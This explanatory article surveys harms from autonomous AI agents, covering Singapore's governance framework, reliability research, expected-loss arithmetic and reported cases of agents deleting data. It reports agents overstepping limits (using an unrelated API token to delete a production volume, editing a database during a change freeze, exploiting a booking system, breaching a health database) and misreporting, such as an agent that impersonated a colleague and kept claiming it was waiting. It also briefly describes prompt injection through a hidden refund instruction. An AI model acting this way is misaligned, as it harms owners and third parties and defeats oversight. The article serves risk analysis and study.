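# Harms of autonomous AI agents: biased actions, data leaks, misuse of intellectual property and costly errors

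## What an AI agent is and which harms it inherits from chatbots

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that plans and takes several steps with tools to reach a goal set by a user. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a customer database, a web browser or a payment service. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but only returns text, and a person decides whether to act on it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, screen job applicants and run payroll, and individuals use them to book gym classes and buy second-hand goods.

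Language models are known to invent facts, treat groups of people differently, disclose private information and reproduce protected work. When a chatbot does any of this, the damage usually depends on a reader, who has a chance to notice the problem. An agent with the same faults may send an email, reject an applicant or move money before anyone checks.

Researchers were concerned about AI agents before useful products existed. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) named four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it receives a goal without instructions for reaching it, affects the world without a person in between, pursues a measurable objective, and plans over a long horizon. The paper added that none of this takes responsibility away from the people behind the system. Early agents were on the market by the time *Through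 the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) reported on a policy workshop at Georgetown University, but the one participants tried reserved the wrong book at the wrong library branch.

### The parts of an agent, and one refund

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now at version 1.5) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework divides an agent into parts, some of which an ordinary chatbot also has: the model, the instructions (standing text that sets the agent's role and limits) and the memory, which holds earlier interactions or outside knowledge. An agent adds planning, tools, and protocols, which are standard formats for reaching tools and other agents. The framework also includes controls (access permissions, automatic checks on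 behaviour and human approvals) and a log of what the agent did.

Scaffolding connects the other parts of an agent. Toner and colleagues describe it as fairly simple software that feeds prompts to the model and converts the model's output into commands for other systems.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests by email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $45 back. The scaffolding puts her email into a prompt, together with the shop's instructions (refunds within 30 days of delivery, anything above $100 goes to a supervisor) and anything stored in memory about her. The model outputs a short plan and a request, in a fixed format, to run the order-lookup tool on the order number in the email. The scaffolding checks that the agent has permission to read orders, runs the lookup and adds the result to the next prompt. The result shows that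 the kettle was delivered 12 days ago and that the customer paid $45 by card. The model then requests the refund tool, with the order number and the amount as inputs. The amount is under the limit, so the call goes through and the payment service sends the money. Another call emails a confirmation. The model then outputs that the task is complete, and the loop stops. Each call and its result remain in the log.

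The model only produced text, including the tool calls, which the scaffolding then carried out. In a chat window, the same model would have drafted a recommendation for a clerk, who might have noticed that the order number belonged to somebody else. When the model runs as an agent, a wrong digit goes straight into the refund call. The customer's email also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, someone could hide an instruction to refund a different order in a line of white text under the signature.

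The confirmation email alone would not reveal most of these problems, so a tester also has to look at the agent's steps. IMDA launched a testing kit in October 2026 that does this. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the kit covers whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including the tools it used, the data it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

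### Action-space and autonomy

How much harm the refund agent could do depends first on its action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. IMDA distinguishes between tools that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot affect other systems, and tools that reach an organisation's internal systems or those of outsiders. It also distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. Without the refund tool, the shop's agent could look up orders but could not pay out money. Computer-use agents have the widest action-space. They operate a browser and a desktop much as a person does, so they can do nearly anything a person can do at a keyboard.

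Autonomy is how far an agent decides its own steps without a person's approval. It depends on how closely people are involved and on whether the instructions prescribe a fixed procedure or leave the agent to use its own judgement. An agent can have a large action-space but little autonomy, or the reverse. For example, a coding agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that is free to search and read any file, but cannot change them, has more autonomy and a smaller action-space.

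IMDA gives four levels of human involvement, which it adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The right-hand column applies them to the refund desk.

| Level | What the person does | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each lookup, refund and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over or pause the agent at any time | A clerk approves each refund |
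| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | A supervisor sees refunds above $100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | A manager goes through the log once a month |

The cracked kettle was an example of the third level. But the nominal level can be misleading. A clerk who has to approve several hundred lookups a day may soon approve them all without reading them. IMDA warns of this automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily, especially after it has worked well.

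### How many tools can change something

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, estimated the range of actions AI agents can take by counting the tools available to them. Most public tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024, and developers publish them in packages called MCP servers. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 candidate servers, of which 19,388 were genuine. These held 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

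A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools access and read data. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. Action tools directly modify something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending emails or steering drones. As a check, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

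Of the published tools, 36% were for action, 51% for perception and 13% for reasoning. But the share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are also the hardest to restrict, because the same browser tool can fetch a necessary file or malware. The number of servers able to execute a payment also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

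The 65% is calculated from server downloads, so it does not measure the share of agents' steps that change something. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and an installed server may never be used. The calculation also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once. The sample is skewed towards software and IT work, which accounts for about 90% of server downloads. The action class is broad enough to include logging in to a service and running code in a sandbox, which by IMDA's definition cannot affect any other system. However, the count leaves out the private tools that companies build for themselves. The direction of the trend is more reliable than its level, since company-published tools showed the same trend.

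### Five kinds of harm

IMDA lists five ways in which a malfunctioning agent does damage:

- Erroneous actions, such as an appointment on the wrong date or flawed code. How bad these are depends on the case: a mistaken medical appointment can affect a patient's health.
- Unauthorised actions, where the agent goes beyond its permitted scope, for instance by skipping an approval that company policy requires.
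- Biased or unfair actions, in hiring, in paying out grants or in choosing suppliers.
- Data breaches. An attacker may exploit the agent, or the agent may simply fail to recognise that data is sensitive. IMDA includes wrongly altering data here as well as exposing it.
- Disruption to connected systems, such as deleting the code of a live product or swamping another organisation's service with requests.

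"The risks themselves are familiar," IMDA writes, because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both. In an agent, these faults appear through different components. Hallucination, which in a chatbot produces a false sentence, can lead an agent to make a plan that contradicts what the user asked for, call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong input. Bias can affect which tools an agent calls and how. A badly chosen protocol connection can send the user's data to a stranger's server.

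IMDA's framework gives an example from a trial that Google ran with Singaporean agencies, in which an agent filled in applications for social assistance. The testers checked whether the agent left out personal details that the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. Chatbots also overshare, but this agent was entering the unnecessary details in a government form.

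As an account of causes, the claim holds up well, and Toner and colleagues had already described many of the risks of agents as continuations of those of other AI. It fits some of the five harms better than others. Unauthorised actions and disruption have hardly any precedent in plain chatbots, which have no permissions to exceed and no connected systems to bring down. Chan and colleagues went further and treated agency as a source of harm distinct from mistakes and bugs, because a system that works as built can still reach its goal by a route nobody foresaw. IMDA itself added a passage on groups of agents in version 1.5. In one example, a support agent grants refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks them. IMDA leaves open how far such risks differ in kind. Singapore's government takes a similar middle position. A minister told parliament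 in October 2026 that agents create new dimensions of risk, that existing rules apply to them, and that officials are reviewing how to adapt those rules to greater autonomy (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

Intellectual property is not one of the five items. The list puts trade secrets under data breaches and omits copyright and licences, although the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore is among the agencies IMDA thanks. The omission matters because an agent can copy protected work without a data breach. The material is often public, every step may be within the agent's permissions, and the result may look correct to the person who asked for it. If a coding agent copies a licensed function into a product and then releases the product, none of the five headings describes the harm well, and the injured rights holder may never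 have dealt with the agent or its owner.

### Who bears the harm

The same malfunction can harm different people. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue that safety tests concentrate on agents that help criminals hurt outsiders and neglect agents that hurt the organisation running them. They define the owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and answers for its actions. Owner-harm occurs when the agent's actions help leave the owner worse off than before, whether the agent errs or an attacker manipulates it.

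A lot hangs on *U*. If it counts only cash, every legitimate refund is a harm to the shop.

Zhang and Jiang sort owner-harm into eight categories:

- leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys
- exposed infrastructure, for example a database left open by careless settings
- exposed personal or confidential business data
- leaks from the owner's inner circle, such as client lists or merger talks
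- destroyed assets
- data smuggled out through tools the agent is allowed to use
- hijacking, where an attacker gains lasting control of the agent
- unauthorised autonomy, where the agent takes a consequential step without the confirmation it needed

Some of the illustrations are weak. For example, one concerns Samsung employees who pasted source code into ChatGPT themselves. The experiment also shows less than its headline suggests. The researchers' own safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a test of generic crime but only 4 of 27 attacks in a test closer to owner-harm. An ordinary language model used as a classifier scored around 60% on both, so the gap reflects their system's hand-written rules more than any special difficulty in detecting owner-harm. The definition is still useful because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts about the owner. For example, forwarding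 a contract to an outside address is routine if the recipient is the owner's lawyer.

Third parties are people or organisations outside the arrangement between the agent and its owner. Chee reports two cases from 2026. In Australia, an agent assigned to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. The gym agent was working for its user when it removed the other person, so a check that considered only the user's interests could have approved the action.

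Harm to the public affects people who have no dealings with the agent or its task. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database in 2026, which Tan describes as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Public harm can also build up without a break-in. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at rival firms that observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones, so that all buyers pay more. These groups overlap. If the refund agent emailed one customer's order history to another, the customer would lose her privacy and the shop would be responsible for a data breach.

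## Why a wrong action costs more than a wrong answer

Suppose a company has 1,000 supplier invoices to pay. It could use a chatbot that reads each invoice and drafts a payment for a clerk to enter, or an agent that connects to the bank and makes the payments itself. Both run on the same model, which occasionally misreads an amount or picks the wrong supplier.

When an AI system only produces text, a person can catch a mistake before acting on it. A refund clerk, for example, can check the system's answer before any money moves. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call the harms of text-only systems "blunted" for this reason. An agent can act without that check, and some actions can't be undone. A wrong action can also cause errors in later steps, and an agent may repeat it thousands of times before anyone looks. Other agents running on the same model may be making the same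 mistake, and people and systems may have relied on the result by the time someone finds it.

### A model of the expected loss

A simple formula covers most of this:

expected loss = number of tasks × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × average loss after any reversal

In an example with invented figures, an agent that gets 1% of 1,000 invoices wrong makes ten wrong payments. Staff can reverse half of them for $10 each, and the other half cost $1,000 each, so the average loss per wrong payment is $505. Without checks, the company loses $5,050. If a clerk catches nine of the ten errors before payment, the expected loss falls to $505.

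Checking prevents $4,545 of losses here, so it saves money only if the clerk's time costs less than about $4.55 per invoice.

| Case (all figures invented) | Tasks | Error rate | Uncaught | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, reader catches 9 errors in 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | $505 | $505 |
| Chatbot, reader catches 1 error in 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | $505 | $4,545 |
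| Unchecked agent | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | $505 | $5,050 |
| Unchecked agent, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 1% | 100% | $505 | $50,500 |
| Unchecked agent, 9 errors in 10 reversible for $10 | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | $109 | $1,090 |
| Unchecked agent, one tenth of the errors | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | $505 | $505 |

Making errors easier to reverse cuts the agent's loss by almost four fifths, even though the agent is no more accurate. The higher volume raises the total loss, but this is less alarming because the company also gets ten times as many invoices paid and the loss per invoice stays at $5.05.

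An agent's speed increases the damage when one fault affects every task until somebody notices. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent starts reading the invoice number as the amount. If nobody notices for an hour, the agent could make 2,000 wrong payments, which at $505 each comes to about $1 million. A clerk making the same mistake might make 20 in that time, for a total of $10,100. IMDA warns that agents act too quickly for oversight to reliably stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. The same danger had already appeared in ordinary trading software at the brokerage Knight Capital in 2012.

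### What it takes to undo an action

An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it, but an email to a customer is harder to take back. IMDA adds that a change becomes difficult to reverse once it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition. If an agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, a backup doesn't help because that person has already received the file.

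The two researchers sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes. The lowest class, which includes tools that only read, held 62.1% of them. The irreversible class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders, held 21.5%, or 57% of the 203 tools above the lowest class. The researchers produced these draft labels with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, also with AI assistance, and agreed with the draft on 75 but chose a higher class for 67, so the boundaries are far from settled. The percentages are also shares of published tools and don't show how often agents use each one.

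An agent's action can become harder to undo over time because other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi had one program edit a file and a second writer then change it. Reverting to the saved copy restored the original text but erased the second writer's changes. Removing a database table that an agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had added since. Orders for physical goods can be hard to reverse too. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order far too much or too little. Correcting the figure does not return goods that have already been delivered.

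Sometimes an agent gets no confirmation that its action went through. A payment service may charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription, then lose the connection before it confirms. The agent gets a time-out and tries again, and the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 12 workflows both normally and with the confirmation lost after the change had taken effect. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they completed the faulty one only 47% of the time. With a simple rule to retry after any error, 53% of trials duplicated the effect.

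The main experiment used two small open models, and the retry rule was part of the surrounding software, so the model was only part of the cause. But the gap also appeared with commercial models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark, LIMBO, which included episodes where the original request was still in progress or arrived twice. Frontier models duplicated a change in 56–74% of those episodes, whereas asking a chatbot the same question twice does no damage.

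### Errors over many steps

An agent may need five steps to pay an invoice and 50 or more to fix software. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. That chance falls below half at 69 steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the chance for 50 steps is about 95%.

The error rate in the loss formula applies to whole tasks, so small differences in the error rate per step can greatly change the expected loss. If the invoice agent needed 50 steps per payment, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and any error ruined the payment, about 39% of payments would go wrong instead of 1%. The expected loss would rise from $5,050 to roughly $200,000.

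Real agents work differently, because their errors are not independent and they can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents recovered 72% of the time. Their own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message alerted them. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but recovered only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them less help in correcting it.

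One mistake can also lead an agent to make more. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this increase may come from the tasks, since an agent will make several mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, whether or not one causes the next. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, but they also cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history, so at least part of the effect is causal.

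In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the account kept its new name.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs to find where each had gone wrong. The error typically occurred early, about 18% of the way through the runs for which they could measure this. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has checked how closely people would agree with its annotations. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents correct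 their mistakes.

The same paper uses a small mathematical model with illustrative parameters to show how much repair matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent makes new errors at the same rate but has a 25% chance per step of fixing an existing one, about 60% survive.

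Assuming that errors are independent can even overstate how many tasks go wrong. Imagine 100 tasks of 50 steps each, with an average error rate of 1%, which makes 50 errors in all. If the errors are independent, they affect about 39 tasks. If they always come five in a row, they affect at most ten tasks, each with at least five errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar pattern, in which agent runs tend either to end well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot reliably predict which.

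*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone does not explain the faster fall, because at a fixed average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks without errors, as in the example above. The faster fall suggests that the error rate itself rises in longer tasks, perhaps because their steps are harder or because the agent is working from earlier mistakes.

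### Copies of one model

A thousand agents running on one model may misread the same invoice in the same way on the same day, whereas a thousand clerks would make different mistakes. Stein notes that a fault in a widely used model affects every agent built on it, and that a single bad update could cause failures across financial systems at once.

If losses simply add up, the loss formula gives the same total for ten errors on one day as for ten errors over a year. But each error can cost more when many happen at once, for instance if a supplier has to deal with wrong payments from all its customers in one morning, or if many agents withdraw money from a bank together. Stein calls structural risks of this kind mostly theoretical so far.

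Shared errors are a more immediate problem when one agent checks another. Suppose a second agent reviews the invoice payments and catches nine in ten errors in a general test. If it does as well on the first agent's errors, the expected loss falls to $505. But if it runs on the same model and misreads the same invoices, it might miss six in ten, and the expected loss would be $3,030. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a checker accepts the errors the first agent makes. They expect copies of a model to share errors but did not measure how often this happens.

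### How reliable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear and car safety to define twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well the agent copes when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
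- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

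The formula for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average scores between 0.55 and 0.87. An older range of 30% to 75% came from a faulty formula that gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same result.

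Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

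The size of the gap depends partly on the measures, because accuracy and reliability have no common unit. The least accurate model scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, mostly by failing consistently. That score makes some sense, because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails. Intermittent failures are harder to guard against. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence did not help to separate right results from wrong ones, so a company that can check only a tenth of the payments would not know which ones to check.

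The researchers measure safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, much as the loss formula does. They leave this measure out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The six highest-ranked models broke a rule in 1–6% of tasks. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model judged the violations and the researchers tested only one agent set-up per benchmark.

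In *New Paper*, their blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong. If the results kept improving in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, though they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last. Accuracy could also become high enough to make the other measures irrelevant, which they say would take 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work with high stakes. At 99.9% accuracy, the unchecked agent in the invoice example loses only as much as the chatbot with a careful reader.

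### Singapore's risk factors

Few organisations can put numbers into the loss formula before they deploy an agent. IMDA's framework instead lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a failure, and gives a lower-risk and a higher-risk example for each.

| | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
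| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Personal data of customers |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Sandboxed or internal tools | Sending data to outside services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating a whole computer |
| Impact | Reversibility | Scheduling meetings | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step itself |
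| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | Built in-house, with full visibility | A vendor's agent with little transparency |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

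External systems appear under both headings because an agent that can reach them can damage more and is also more likely to come across hidden instructions. The outside provider matters partly because a customer who cannot see what the agent does will catch fewer of its errors.

The tables have no factor for the number of tasks. IMDA treats speed and volume separately, as things that worsen every other risk. It also doesn't weight the factors, so two organisations could fill in the same tables and disagree about whether to go ahead.

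### Objections

Chatbots can do serious harm too. New York City's chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, and Air Canada's misinformed a passenger about a fare. In both cases people could read the answer before acting on it, but they had asked because they did not know the answer themselves. If a reader catches only one error in ten, the chatbot's expected loss in the invoice example is $4,545, almost as much as the agent's. Even an expert may stop checking after weeks of correct drafts. The extra cost of a wrong action therefore depends on whether the reader of an answer can judge it and still checks it.

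Many actions are also easy to undo. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The company classed 60% as minor and fully reversible, including password resets and access requests, and lets its agent handle those without an engineer. Only 10% were classed as high in severity and hard to reverse.

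Rahman and colleagues likewise found just 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, but 75% of them were irreversible. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment, and the test still scored the run as solved.

However, an action described as reversible may not be fully reversible. Dayos can withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake, but the person may already have read the files, in which case the action doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's third condition. Somebody also has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it, and the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

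The strongest objection is that an agent may make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces. The examples so far compared it with a chatbot and a careful clerk, but many companies have a clerk who works without AI. If that clerk gets 4% of payments wrong and notices half of the errors in time, 20 get through, and the company loses $10,100. The unchecked agent would halve the loss. Rabanser and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so their results cannot show how often an agent would do better. A company comparing the two would also need to look at how the errors are distributed. A tired clerk makes a few mistakes in an afternoon, while an agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout may get every payment to that supplier wrong until someone complains.

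## Deleted data and disrupted systems

Since 2025, companies and individual developers have reported AI agents deleting databases, project files and family photographs, and in one case taking a cloud service offline. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder and its hosting company published detailed accounts, which agree on most of what happened.

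### The PocketOS deletion

The agent belonged to Cursor, a coding tool from a San Francisco company, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted PocketOS's database. Some news reports linked Cursor to the wrong company. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, described it as Railway's editor, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates it. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, treats Cursor, Anthropic and Railway as separate suppliers. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists Cursor among the outside tools that can connect to its platform.

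On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, separate from the live production system that customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway's servers.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which works much like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the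 same delay to that interface.

Crane and Railway describe the token differently, but their descriptions are compatible because Crane is talking about its purpose and Railway about its permissions. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could do anything else. Abdelwahab calls it an account-scoped token, the broadest type, which gives access to everything in a customer's account. Railway (2026) repeats this in its list of product changes and adds that the token was on a developer's machine.

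Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Railway is better placed to know which tokens it offered. But limiting a token to one environment doesn't limit it to one kind of operation, so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

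The regular backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them with the volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation lists this as a limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

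Railway later recovered the data, as Crane said in a 27 April message reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. By then PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters. The first claim seems to conflict with the documentation and with a support thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, in which Railway said it was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both.

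PocketOS may also have been lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume rather than only the data inside it. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same help after a mistaken command wiped the contents of its database. It was told that its case was very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

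Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and much of the news coverage was about its answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This so-called confession is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action just from the record of that action. The agent also quoted a safety rule about destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, though it had not used Git to delete the volume. Railway independently confirms the token, the command and the deletion, so the main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation.

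### Other reported deletions

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed the live database of a personal website. In July 2026, a developer connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare versions of the database's structure. Prisma makes this comparison using a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live one.

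Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared completely because the outdated files Prisma was rebuilding from did not include them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. The command was a comparison and did not mention deleting anything, so someone reviewing commands quickly could easily have approved it.

The September 2026 case of the 48,000 files also began with a test copy. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock-options data without touching the original files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files elsewhere on the computer.

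While clearing out the old test environment, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 were live files. The agent also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

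Each of these cases rests on a single user's Reddit post, and the second post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* said that the agent had "allegedly" deleted the files in 103 seconds. Three days later, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarised that article and presented the deletion as fact. InternetUA's report is also based on TechRadar's, so all three articles depend on one user's account.

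In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database although the founder had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent later acknowledged in writing that it had acted without permission during the freeze. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident records, recounts the case from earlier reports.

The Swedish television case probably did not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the claim in the headline, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown.

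TV4's programme director then said that the cause was human and that the backup had failed. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, fairly objected that this first statement did not rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in that finding, but nobody has contradicted it on the record. The raw footage survives, and the editors have to cut the season again for release in 2027.

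| Case | Reported mistake | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent changed a live database during a freeze | The founder's report and the agent's own text |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted a production volume while working in staging | Statements by the founder and the hosting company |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Agent named the live database as the disposable one | One Reddit post |
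| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Agent followed links out of a test folder | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Human error, according to TV4 | Unnamed sources for the AI claim, which TV4 denies |

### Shared causes

In three of the four cases involving an agent, the agent misidentified what it was working on and had little information that pointed to the mistake. The volume ID in the PocketOS command was a string of letters and digits that did not identify the volume as production, and a junction looks like any other folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar case, in which an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

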